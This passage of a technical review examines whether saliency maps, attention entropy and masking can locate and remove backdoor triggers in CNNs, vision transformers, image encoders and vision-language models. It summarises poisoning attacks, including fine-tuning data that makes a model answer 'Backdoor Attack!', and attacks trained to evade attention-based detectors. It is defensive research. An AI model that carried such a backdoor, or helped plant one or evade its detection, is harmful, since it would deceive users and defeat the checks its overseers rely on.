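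$$\hat x=\tilde x\odot(1-S)+x\odot S$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The marked pixels therefore come from the original and the rest from the triggered image. If the map ranks the trigger pixels first, a small $k$ should be enough to stop the backdoor. Yang and colleagues record the attack success rate on the repaired images and the trigger recall, which is the share of trigger pixels inside the mask. They also measure how much of the trigger's effect on the target's score $f_t$ is left after the repair:

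$$r=\frac{f_t(\hat x)-f_t(x)}{f_t(\tilde x)-f_t(x)}$$

In the invented two-feature network of the previous section, the target scored −0.5 without the patch and 3.5 with it. A repair that lowered the score to 0.5 would give $r=0.25$, meaning that a quarter of the patch's effect would remain. A similar fraction measures how far the true label's score recovers. All the methods were better at lowering the target's score than at restoring the true label's.

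The backdoors were strong. On CIFAR10, a clean ResNet-18 gave the target label on 0.8% of triggered images, while backdoored ones gave it on 99.3% to 100%, depending on the trigger's visibility. The trigger is therefore enough to produce the target label, but trigger recall still relies on the untested assumption that the network uses every trigger pixel.

Yang and colleagues tested nine methods on CIFAR10, German traffic signs and ImageNet. They included plain gradients, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, as well as SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Methods that score individual pixels generally found visible triggers better than Grad-CAM did, as expected given its coarse grid. Gradient methods tended to score highest, and integration methods were more consistent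 across data sets. The researchers left out LIME and occlusion because they considered them unreliable and slow, so BackX provides no evidence for or against LIME's high recovery rates.

The benchmark also includes invisible triggers, which are faint patterns that differ from image to image. Pixel-level methods did well on these too, and Grad-CAM was competitive. On larger images, replacing random pixels could remove the invisible triggers, so Yang and colleagues excluded ImageNet from this part. Removing a trigger by replacing the pixels a map highlights is evidence for the map only if a random map does worse.

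The heatmaps' scores depended on choices that a reader cannot see in the printed image. Plain gradients worked better when the researchers ignored the sign of each value. Grad-CAM worked better with the softmax probability, while integration methods worked better with the model's raw output before the softmax. The difference between using probabilities and using raw outputs shrank as the number of classes grew.

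Making the trigger more visible did not improve the maps' trigger recall, and raising the poison rate had only a limited effect on it. Yet on the traffic signs, raising the poison rate from 0.1% to 10% increased the attack success rate from 74.5% to 100%. Trigger recall therefore seems to be a poor measure of how well a network has learned its backdoor.

### Maps that hardly depend on the network

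Guided Grad-CAM had the highest average overlap in Lin and colleagues' comparison, but there is reason to doubt that its maps show what a network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer, starting from the output, and redrew the maps at each step. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same in every network and data set they tried.

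"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also tested networks trained on shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise over 95% of its training examples but does no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, much as it would for a properly trained network. When several layers of a network were given random weights, integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird, but the positive and negative values were scrambled. A correlation with the original map that took account of sign fell to zero almost at once, yet someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed the change.

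The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. A patch with crisp borders could stand out in such a map even if the network ignored it. Lin and colleagues' scores can't rule this out, because they come only from backdoored networks. The recovery rate can't rule it out either, because any box that covers the patch will remove the trigger, even if the box came from an edge detector.

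Studies disagree about guided backpropagation. The experiments in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that decided the label, and its maps looked different from those of a network with random weights. The paper attributes the original failure partly to the choice of images. But *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified do respond to random weights. This fits the original result, because guided backpropagation modifies the gradients.

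Researchers still use the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that a vision transformer's maps changed greatly when its weights were randomised. However, passing shows only that a map depends on the network in some way, and the map can still be wrong about a particular trigger.

The two-object images resemble a triggered photograph, in which the patch competes with the user's object. Results on these images suggest that guided backpropagation may do better on triggers than the random-weight check implies. A benchmark still needs to measure how well a method could score without using the network.

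### Sixteen methods against an edge detector

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested 16 heatmap methods from a standard software library, ten based on gradients and six on changing the image, on a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 with the same patch triggers. For each of 100 photographs, they computed the correlation between each method's heatmap and a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. They did the same for the output of an edge detector.

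Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Plain gradients, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and Shapley value sampling beat it slightly on average. The other ten methods, including integrated gradients and Guided Grad-CAM, did not beat it on average. The test conditions were favourable because the researchers already had images containing the trigger, which someone checking an unfamiliar model usually would not have.

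The correlation may be unfair to some methods, though. The patch was 64 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, so it covered about 8% of the area. Imagine a map that marks a quarter of the trigger's pixels and nothing outside it. Its correlation with the full mask is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-p)}{1-qp}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times0.918}{1-0.25\times0.082}}\approx0.48$$

where $p$ is the share of the image that the trigger covers and $q$ is the share of the trigger that the map marks. A map that made no mistakes about location would thus get less than half marks. Occlusion produces solid blocks, which suits a solid square mask, whereas gradient maps tend to be speckled. This could account for part of occlusion's lead. It doesn't excuse a method that loses to an edge detector, because edges are a poor match for a solid square too.

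### Can people name the trigger?

Casper and colleagues' larger experiment tested whether people could identify triggers from the output of interpretability tools. They planted 12 triggers in one ResNet-50. Four were patches, such as a smiley face or a strawberry. Four were styles, which redraw the whole picture in a texture such as elephant skin or jellybeans. The other four were everyday objects already in the photograph: a fork, an apple, a sandwich or a donut. The attack success rate was 92% to 98% for patches, 82% to 100% for styles and 31% to 43% for natural objects. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

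In this experiment, the researchers used feature synthesis instead of heatmaps, because a heatmap can only highlight a trigger that is already in the image. Feature synthesis builds new images that push the network towards a chosen label. If the network has learned to call anything with a fork in it a cicada, an image built to maximise "cicada" might contain something like a fork. The researchers tested seven existing methods and two of their own.

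A thousand people took part, in groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the output of one method, and the tenth saw the output of all nine. For each trigger, participants chose from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method helped them choose correctly more than half the time. The group that saw all nine did slightly better than any other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. None of the methods worked for style triggers.

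The 2024 competition used the same network and challenged contestants to beat the earlier best score of 49%. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that an entry by Jieun Yun and colleagues set a new record with an improved image generator. Contestants also had to name four secret triggers, all natural objects, without a list of options. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, with attack success rates from 17.6% to 40.0%. Of the five entries, two named all four objects, two named three and one named only the spoon.

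Both entries that found all four compared the backdoored network with a clean one. Angus Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, measures how sensitive a network is to concepts described in words, then lists the concepts that matter more to the backdoored network than to an ordinary network trained on ImageNet. Yun and colleagues looked for differences between the two networks' predictions. With only five entries, this could be a coincidence, but the comparison removes features that any network would associate with the target label, and those features can easily obscure a trigger.

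Together, the two studies found methods that helped people identify every patch trigger and every natural-object trigger, but none that worked for style triggers. The style backdoors were among the strongest in the network, while the natural-object ones were by far the weakest. How easily people can find a trigger with these tools evidently depends more on its type than on how well the network has learned it.

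### Cues that nobody was looking for

In most of these tests, someone already knew the right answer. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examined the harder case in which the user doesn't. The researchers trained models that verifiably relied on a misleading cue in the training data, then tested three kinds of explanation, including heatmaps. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know about the cue, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background.

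They also found the opposite error, where heatmaps could indicate that a model depended on a cue when it didn't. This is more damaging for anyone using a map as evidence of a backdoor, because a false alarm makes a clean model look backdoored, while a missed trigger only makes the map useless.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective after all. It proposes a common score for explanation methods when the cue is unknown, based on how explanations differ between models that rely on the cue and models that don't. This is a reasonable way to rank methods, but a user who has downloaded a single model may have no clean model to compare it with.

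Knowing where to look doesn't always help either. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xiaoyun Xu, Zhuoran Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows examples in which a backdoored model's Grad-CAM maps are indistinguishable from a clean model's, even though the attack has a high success rate.

### Other explanations put to the same test

Researchers have used planted backdoors to test explanations other than heatmaps. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) tested methods for finding the training images responsible for a prediction. The attacker's examples made up 1% of a CIFAR10 training set, and the best method retrieved nearly all of the relevant ones.

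*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) applied the idea to a language model with an attack success rate of 80.9%. Removing the 10% of training examples that the best method ranked highest cut the rate to about 5%, with little change in accuracy on clean inputs. This intervention on the training data confirms that the highlighted examples carried the backdoor. As in BackX, the results depended on which output was explained. The same method scored 0.872 out of 1 for precision and recall when it explained the score of the answer, but 0.481 when it explained the training loss.

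Localisation has also worked well in some vision-language models. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) reports that combining input attribution with hidden-state analysis ranked the trigger word first in 499 of 500 cases for a backdoor built into the design of Qwen3-VL.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) gives a reason for caution even about consistent explanations. The backdoor made a language model answer in French, and the researchers used gradients to rank the internal features that favoured French over English. In a late layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, three features qualified as drivers, appearing in the top 20 on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts. But a late feature can rank highly because it helps produce the French words, even if changing it doesn't affect the backdoor. The ranking can't distinguish such features from ones that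 control the backdoor, so the researchers also switched features off and amplified them to see whether the model's answers changed.

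## Vision transformers and image encoders: covering the highlighted region

If a heatmap correctly shows which part of an image produced the attacker's target output, covering that part should prevent that output. Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) built a defence on this idea in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*. They had planted the same kind of backdoor in convolutional networks and vision transformers. The brightest part of the heatmap usually fell on the trigger in the transformers, but it missed the trigger in the convolutional networks even when the attack had succeeded.

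### One backdoor in six networks

The heatmaps come from experiments with a hidden-trigger attack, in which no training image visibly contains the trigger. Each poisoned image looks like an ordinary photograph of the target class and has the right label, but slight changes to its pixels give it internal features close to those of a triggered photograph from another class. For example, a poisoned photograph of an iPod might have features similar to those of a mountain bike with the trigger on it. After training, the trigger makes the network label real mountain bikes as iPods.

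The researchers tried ten such pairs of ImageNet classes, with 600 poisoned images per pair, or about 0.05% of the training set. The trigger was a square 30 pixels wide that covered less than 2% of the picture. They took trained networks and retrained only the last linear layer on the poisoned data. The networks included the convolutional VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, the transformers ViT-Base and CaiT, and PatchConv, a convolutional network that gathers its final features with an attention block.

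For the three purely convolutional networks, the heatmaps came from Grad-CAM. For the others they came from GradRollout, which multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of a chosen class's score, averages over the heads and then combines the layers. For layer $\ell$ with $H$ heads, the average is

$$\bar A^{(\ell)}=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H} G^{(\ell,h)}\odot A^{(\ell,h)}$$

where $A$ holds the attention weights and $G$ the gradients. The gradients make the map specific to one class, as in Grad-CAM. Every map explained the class that the network had predicted. The researchers placed a block the size of the trigger at the brightest spot and measured how well the two squares overlapped, with 1 for a perfect match.

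| Network | Heatmap method | Overlap with trigger | Attack success, uncovered | Attack success, covered | Clean accuracy, uncovered | Clean accuracy, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 0.19 | 55.0% | 49.0% | 71.6% | 59.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Grad-CAM | 0.07 | 41.8% | 42.6% | 66.7% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.04 | 34.8% | 37.2% | 73.9% | 63.5% |
| ViT-Base | GradRollout | 0.47 | 61.4% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 76.9% |
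| PatchConv | GradRollout | 0.27 | 38.4% | 14.4% | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| CaiT | GradRollout | 0.66 | 81.6% | 31.0% | 81.7% | 74.2% |

The CaiT row uses the revised figures from the later version of the study, *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues, 2024).

A block placed at random would score less than 0.02 on average, so ResNet-50's maps were only slightly better than guesses. Grad-CAM's coarse grid can't fully explain their low scores. On a 224-pixel image, the cells of ResNet-50's last layer are 32 pixels wide, and a block centred on the cell containing the trigger's midpoint would score at least 0.12.

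The averages also seem to include triggered images on which the attack failed, where a map of the predicted class would not be expected to highlight the trigger. But the attack succeeded on 34.8% of ResNet-50's images, so perfect maps on those images alone would have given an average of about 0.35.

### Architecture or heatmap method?

The contrast has two possible causes, because the heatmap method changed along with the architecture. Subramanya and colleagues attribute it to the architecture. They tried two other heatmap methods on ResNet-18, Score-CAM and Full-Gradient, and covering the brightest spot still didn't reduce the attack success rate. This makes it less likely that the failure was specific to Grad-CAM, but they didn't apply any single method to both kinds of network. They could have used occlusion on both, since it needs only images and outputs. PatchConv is mostly convolutional,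 and its map came from GradRollout. Its overlap of 0.27 is closer to VGG-16's than to CaiT's, but this doesn't establish the cause either.

Heatmaps of convolutional networks can find triggers in other attacks. Subramanya and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 version that earlier work succeeded with visible triggers in the training data. In Lin and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks, replacing the region that Grad-CAM highlighted usually restored the correct label. The hidden-trigger attack may therefore be part of the explanation. Its poisoned images imitate the features of a whole photograph, including both the object and the trigger, so the last layer may learn to count some features of a mountain bike as evidence for "iPod". A map for "iPod" that was bright on the bike would then be accurate, even though adding the trigger changed the prediction.

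The frozen layers also limit what the transformers' maps can show about learning, as they may have done for AlexNet. On a triggered image, the backdoored ViT-Base has the same attention weights as a clean model with the same frozen layers, so the poisoned data can change the map only through the gradients. ViT-Base therefore learned from the poisoned data to predict the attacker's target but not to attend to the trigger square, though it may have attended to the square already.

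An experiment in the supplement to *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* makes this more plausible. The researchers pasted patches on half of the ImageNet images and trained a linear classifier to tell which images had a patch. ViT gave the highest accuracy of the architectures they compared. They don't report heatmaps of clean networks for comparison.

### A black square over the bright spot

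The defence draws a map for the predicted class, puts a black square over the brightest spot and runs the network again. Users don't know which images contain a trigger, so they have to do this to every image, which doubles the computation and somewhat reduces accuracy on clean images.

Covering the highlighted region cut the attack success rate in ViT-Base from 61.4% to 16.4% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. In CaiT, clean accuracy fell by 7.5 points, and 31.0% of attacks still succeeded. In the purely convolutional networks, clean accuracy fell by between 10 and 13 points, and the attack success rate barely fell.

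Covering the bright spot made the attack on ResNet-50 slightly more successful. When the target was "iPod", the success rate on images of mountain bikes rose from 42% to 62%, and accuracy on bike images without the trigger fell from 74% to 38%. The covering square presumably hid much of the bike and left the trigger visible. Covering a region can thus help the attacker if the region adds to the target's score but adds even more to the correct label's score. Grad-CAM can't show this because each map is computed for only one score.

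If covering the highlighted region restores the correct label, that is good evidence for the map. Merely losing the attack's target label is weak evidence, since any serious damage to the image might change the prediction. In ViT-Base, the share of triggered images classified correctly rose from 21.4% to 66.0% after covering, not far below the 73.2% for untriggered images covered the same way. In CaiT, it rose from 5.8% to 56.8%. The covered regions must have contained much of what the attack relied on, but little of what the models needed to classify the images correctly.

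The researchers had the advantage of knowing the trigger's size. When they varied the width of the square from 10 to 70 pixels, the defence worked best at 30 pixels, the trigger's width, but nearly every size was better than no defence.

Triggers that aren't confined to one part of the image are harder to cover. WaNet, for example, slightly warps the whole image. Subramanya and colleagues found that this attack succeeded on 41.8% of images in ViT-Base when nothing was covered. Covering a randomly placed square reduced the rate to 39.6%, and covering the highlighted region with a square reduced it to 36.0%. So 2.2 points of the 5.8-point reduction could be achieved without the map. The experiments with patch triggers didn't test a randomly placed square.

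They also tried a blended trigger, a faint cartoon pattern laid over the whole picture. Covering the bright spot cut the trigger's success rate from 86% to 65.2%, according to the supplement. The drop is surprisingly large, since the covering square leaves more than 98% of the pattern in place. This test also lacked a control with a randomly placed square.

The method worked better when the researchers also hid highlighted regions during training, which pushed the network to use more of each picture. In the best variant, they removed the image tokens for those regions instead of painting the regions black. Covering the highlighted region then reduced the attack success rate from 42.0% to 8.0%. Accuracy on untriggered images from the attacked classes was higher than in the ordinary ViT-Base both before and after covering.

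### BackdoorIDS and progressive masking

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, March 2026) presents a method that covers more and more of the picture, which might let it cope with triggers of any shape. The method is for image encoders, which turn an image into an embedding, a vector that another model can use to classify or describe the image. A backdoor in the encoder can affect every system built on it.

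The proposed explanation has two stages. In the first, called attention hijacking, the active trigger receives almost all the attention, so hiding parts of the scene barely changes the embedding. In the second, called attention restoration, the mask hides enough of the trigger to stop it working, attention returns to the scene, and the embedding jumps. In a clean image, attention is more evenly spread, and the embedding changes smoothly as the mask grows.

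The detector divides an image into a 16-by-16 grid and blanks the 256 cells one after another in random order. On average, a random mask over half the image also hides half of the trigger, whether the trigger is a small square or covers everything. That is why the same procedure can work for both. The detector passes each masked version through the encoder and compares embeddings by cosine distance, $d_{ij}=1-\cos(e_i,e_j)$, which is zero when two vectors point the same way. The average distance among the first $k=5$ embeddings sets a radius:

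$$r=s\cdot\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}d_{ij}$$

The scaling factor $s$ is 5 for small networks and 50 for large pretrained ones. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then groups embeddings that lie within this radius of one another, and the detector flags the image if there is more than one group. An active trigger keeps the early embeddings close together, which makes the radius small, so the later jump splits the sequence into more than one group.

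Huang and colleagues tested the detector on four attacks, one of them on two encoders. In each test set, 5% of the images contained the trigger.

| Attack | Trigger | Encoder | Triggered images detected | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | White square | ResNet-18 | 95.8% | 17.4% |
| DRUPE | White square | ResNet-34 | 82.8% | 19.2% |
| BadCLIP | Optimised patch | CLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% |
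| BadCLIP | Optimised patch | CLIP, vision transformer | 95.8% | 25.8% |
| BadVision | Blended over the whole image | LLaVA-1.5's encoder | 97.0% | 23.8% |

The detector caught the blended trigger most often, in 97 of 100 images. But it also flagged about 450 of the 1,900 clean images in that test, so fewer than one in five flagged images contained the trigger. If users reject every flagged image, BadCLIP's success rate on the vision transformer falls from almost 100% to 4.1%, and accuracy on clean images falls from 61.4% to 46.9%.

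DRUPE produced the attacker's target for 89.5% of the triggered images the detector caught, but for only 49.0% of those it missed. The embedding therefore tends to jump when the backdoor works, as the account predicts.

However, none of these figures measures attention, because the detector uses only embeddings. The evidence about attention consists of example maps. The detector also worked on ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, which have no transformer-style attention weights. Any encoder in which the trigger overrides the rest of the picture until the trigger is abruptly lost would produce the same result, whatever its internal mechanism. For a blended trigger, the maps can't show attention moving from trigger to scene, because every patch contains some of both.

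### A retest on other triggers

In November 2026, the same group (Huang, Li and colleagues) returned to the question with *DetectViT*, which examines attention weights directly. For each layer, the method measures how similar the heads' attention maps are and how much the heads differ in attention entropy. Patch triggers drew nearly all heads to the same place. With the blended BadVision trigger, some heads spread their attention widely while others concentrated on a few patches. Similarity between heads detected none of the BadVision images, while the difference in entropy detected 96%. It is hard to explain the effects of both kinds of trigger as attention simply moving to the trigger.

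The researchers also retested BackdoorIDS on more attacks. It again detected 96% of the BadVision images, but only 45% of images with another optimised trigger that covers the whole image. It detected 14.6% of images from a clean-label attack and none with a trigger hidden in the image's low frequencies. The high detection rate for BadVision is therefore not typical of triggers that cover the whole image.

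Its worst result on a patch trigger was against TrojViT, where it detected 5% of triggered images and flagged 10.8% of clean ones. TrojViT puts the backdoor in the classification head and leaves the encoder unmodified, so the embeddings contain little evidence of it. Yet *DetectViT* detected 90.8% of the triggered images from the encoder's attention weights. The attacker had designed the patches for that encoder, and they would draw the same attention in a clean model that shared it. Like the frozen ViT-Base, this model has a working backdoor and attends to the trigger, but training on the backdoor did not produce that attention.

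In other attacks, the unusual attention and the backdoor are harder to separate. When the attacker trained BadCLIP with a penalty on both attention signals, detection fell to 0.3%, but the attack success rate also fell, from almost 100% to 14.9%. With the same penalty, BadViT, another patch attack, still succeeded every time, but its clean accuracy dropped from 83.0% to 40.7% and the detector still caught every triggered image. These experiments change the training and then measure behaviour, so they support a link between attention and the backdoor better than example maps do. However, they cover only a few attacks, and a better training method might produce a backdoor without the unusual attention.

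### When the cover itself changes the answer

A covering test assumes that the blank region gives the model no information. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues found that this is often false. As they blacked out more patches of ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", apparently because it was classifying the pattern of the mask. Its predictions changed quickly even when they blacked out the least important patches first. With a quarter of the image black, its new predictions were largely unrelated to the photograph.

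With a vision transformer, a researcher can remove a region by dropping its tokens, which leaves no black pixels behind. A small vision transformer tested this way usually kept its answer, and when the answer changed, the new one was still related to the picture. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) likewise reports images that transformers classified correctly after some of their tokens were dropped but that ResNet-50 got wrong after masking.

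The bias can make a bad heatmap score as well as a good one. Jain and colleagues removed the regions that different explanations ranked highest and counted how often the model's answer changed. In ResNet-50, the network's own explanation did no better than a random one. In the transformer with dropped tokens, removing the regions ranked highest by the model's own explanation changed the answer most often, as it should.

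This kind of disturbance probably doesn't explain the results for ViT-Base. The black square was small, and the model usually went back to predicting the correct label, which we wouldn't expect if the square had only disrupted the network. The disturbance may well have contributed to the large loss of accuracy in the convolutional networks.

BackdoorIDS is more exposed because it hides far more of the image. Huang and colleagues stop after covering three-quarters of the cells because beyond that even clean images produce large shifts in the embedding. Cell size also matters. On BadCLIP's vision transformer, changing from a 16-by-16 grid to an 8-by-8 grid cut false alarms by about three-quarters, from 25.8% to 6.7%, but also reduced detection from 95.8% to 86.4%.

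Another option is to fill the region with plausible content, as the TRIM defence does. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, cover each cell of a grid in turn and measure how far CLIP's embedding moves. They then outline the objects in the most sensitive cells, test the effect of removing each one, and paint over the suspicious ones. The search relies only on the effect of each change, not on attention weights or gradients. On STL-10, a set of small photographs, the defence cut the success rate of a visible patch from 98.2% to 2.9% and that of a blended trigger from 97.3% to 6.2%. Clean accuracy fell by about five and six points, respectively. They don't compare this with painting over random regions.

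Even a perfect cover would show only that the model's output depended on something in the region. It wouldn't show whether attention weights carried the information or which layers used it. If the model still predicts the backdoor's target class after the region is covered, the region may still have contributed. When a trigger fills the whole image, the model may not need any one small part because the rest is enough.

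Changing the model's internal state avoids some of these problems. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of images that differed only in the trigger and averaged the difference in the network's internal values to get a single direction for the trigger. They then altered the weights so that the network could no longer write along that direction. Across 33 backdoored models, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. The models again gave the correct label for 64.7% of triggered images. Several of the attacks had no visible patch, and the only clear failure was a blended trigger on one data set.

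They also tested the reverse by adding the direction to all the tokens of a clean image, which produced the attacker's target 93.7% of the time. For triggers with a fixed pattern, this worked from the earliest layers. Adding the direction to the class token alone had little effect in early layers, but the success rate then rose sharply over two or three later layers. A map of the class token's attention could therefore look normal in an early layer even though the image tokens already carried the trigger. The method needs a known trigger, so it can only be used to explain a backdoor that has already been found.

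## Vision-language models fine-tuned on a patch trigger

A vision-language model answers in text, so an attacker can train it to give one fixed sentence whatever the user asks about the picture. The attacker may not need access to the model, because some companies fine-tune models on examples that their customers upload, and a few poisoned examples are enough. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*. In their heatmaps, the model's attention concentrated on the trigger and largely left the rest of the picture, which they named "attention collapse". Their method, Believe Your Eyes, uses this concentration to find poisoned examples, and they tested it on whole training sets.

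The researchers fine-tuned two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The four data sets were ScienceQA (school science questions), IconQA (questions about abstract diagrams), Flickr30k (captions for everyday photographs) and RSVQA (questions about satellite images). In 10% of the training images, the researchers placed a black square in the centre, one-sixteenth as wide as the image's shorter side, and replaced the correct answer with "Backdoor Attack!"

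### Turning a heatmap into a number

The method starts by fine-tuning the model on the poisoned data and running it on the same training examples. For each example and each layer, it takes the attention from the first answer token to every image token and averages it over the heads. This gives one heatmap per layer.

The next step measures how widely each heatmap spreads. If $p_t$ is the share of the image attention that falls on token $t$, the attention entropy is

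$$H=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\ln p_t$$

Entropy is highest when every token has the same share. For LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens, this maximum is $\ln 576\approx6.36$ nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. On a square image, the black square overlaps four of the model's patches. Suppose those four tokens together receive 60% of the attention, in equal parts, and the other 572 tokens share the rest evenly. Then

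$$H=-0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{4}-0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{572}\approx1.138+2.906\approx4.04$$

Low entropy means that attention is concentrated somewhere, but the formula ignores location, so the value would be the same if the four tokens showed empty sky. Only the attention map shows where the attention is concentrated. Lyu had already found that entropy dropped similarly in backdoored BERT models, in the heads whose attention shifted to the trigger word.

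Not every layer is useful, so the method looks for layers in which the training examples form two groups. It fits two bell curves to each layer's entropies and measures how far apart they are:

$$\text{separation}=\frac{|\mu_1-\mu_2|}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the centres of the curves, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are their standard deviations. The method keeps layers with a separation of at least 2. For example, if both standard deviations were 0.5, it would keep a layer with centres at 4.0 and 5.8, where the separation is about 2.5, and discard one with centres at 5.0 and 5.8, where it is about 1.1.

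Finally, the method averages each example's entropy over the remaining layers, splits the examples into two groups by their averages and discards the group with lower entropy. The researchers then fine-tune the model again on the other examples. None of these steps requires knowing which examples contain the trigger.

### What the method caught

The table gives the attack success rate before and after cleaning. Recall is the share of poisoned examples that the method flagged, precision is the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

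| Model | Data set | Attack success before | Recall | Precision | F1 | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | ScienceQA | 97.3% | 94.7% | 98.8% | 96.7 | 0.05% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | IconQA | 87.9% | 86.4% | 99.9% | 92.7 | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Flickr30k | 82.8% | 80.3% | 95.8% | 87.4 | 1.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | RSVQA | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 99.6 | 0% |
| InternVL2.5 | ScienceQA | 97.1% | 97.9% | 92.4% | 95.1 | 9.0% |
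| InternVL2.5 | IconQA | 92.1% | 91.0% | 98.9% | 94.8 | 6.9% |
| InternVL2.5 | Flickr30k | 76.6% | 82.0% | 95.7% | 88.3 | 12.4% |
| InternVL2.5 | RSVQA | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 99.5 | 7.2% |

Discarding a random 20% of the examples left LLaVA's attack success rate on ScienceQA at 97.1%, so the cleaning worked because of which examples it removed. But the success rate after cleaning doesn't reliably show how well entropy identifies triggered images. On RSVQA with InternVL2.5, the method missed only about two of 1,000 poisoned examples, yet the attack still succeeded 7.2% of the time. On Flickr30k with LLaVA, it missed about 197, and the attack succeeded 1.4% of the time.

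Recall is more interesting because it closely follows the attack success rate before cleaning, differing by less than three percentage points in seven of the eight rows. Attention may therefore collapse on mostly the same images where the backdoor works, which would be better evidence than any single heatmap. But the comparison is indirect, because recall comes from training images and attack success from test images. Recall and attack success could also rise and fall together for a simpler reason, such as a black square being hard to see in dark photographs. Rong and colleagues could check by comparing the entropy of triggered images where the attack succeeded with that of triggered images where it failed.

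The method's precision depended heavily on which layers it used. On ScienceQA with LLaVA, using every layer instead of selected layers left recall at 95.2% but lowered precision from 98.8% to 48.1%. In a training set of 6,218 examples, about 622 of them poisoned, this raised the number of clean examples wrongly flagged from about seven to about 640. In many layers, then, entropy varies for reasons unrelated to the trigger, so a concentrated heatmap from one of them is weak evidence of a backdoor.

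There is also no single entropy level that marks a collapse on every data set. The researchers flagged every example with an average entropy below 4.5, which would include the worked example above. With LLaVA, this gave an F1 of 71.5 on ScienceQA but only 29.0 on RSVQA.

### Backdoors without a collapse

Liu, Fang and Cong (2026), in *TCAP*, tested Believe Your Eyes on newer models, again with a patch trigger and ScienceQA. It did as well as before on InternVL2.5, with an F1 of 97.9, but scored only 6.7 on LLaVA-NeXT and 25.1 on Qwen3-VL. They conclude that recent models do not necessarily show attention collapse.

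The two low scores have different causes. In LLaVA-NeXT, only 6.1% of the flagged examples were poisoned, fewer than the 10% expected from flagging at random. The triggered images evidently did not tend to have low entropy in the selected layers. In Qwen3-VL, the method flagged 99.9% of the poisoned examples but also about two-thirds of the clean ones. Attention within triggered images may have been concentrated, but if so, it was also concentrated within most clean images.

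The trigger did affect attention in both models. Liu and colleagues measured the share of each head's attention that went to the system instructions, the image and the user's text. When the trigger was present, a few heads in the later layers moved attention from the instructions to the image, while a few others did the reverse. A detector based on these heads reached an F1 of 99.9 on LLaVA-NeXT and 96.4 on Qwen3-VL with the same kind of patch. A heatmap averaged over heads can hide such changes because they partly cancel out, and because it shows only how attention is divided within the image. With a blended trigger on LLaVA-NeXT, averaging over all heads in each layer cut the detector's F1 from 98.9 to 22.3.

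Blended triggers also show why entropy works better for some triggers than for others. Suppose the answer token gives the image a total attention weight of $\alpha$ and concentrates it on the tokens that contain the trigger. Liu and colleagues sum $-a_t\ln a_t$ over the raw weights $a_t$, without first rescaling them to add up to one. With $m$ trigger tokens, the most that this entropy can be is

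$$\alpha\ln\frac{m}{\alpha}$$

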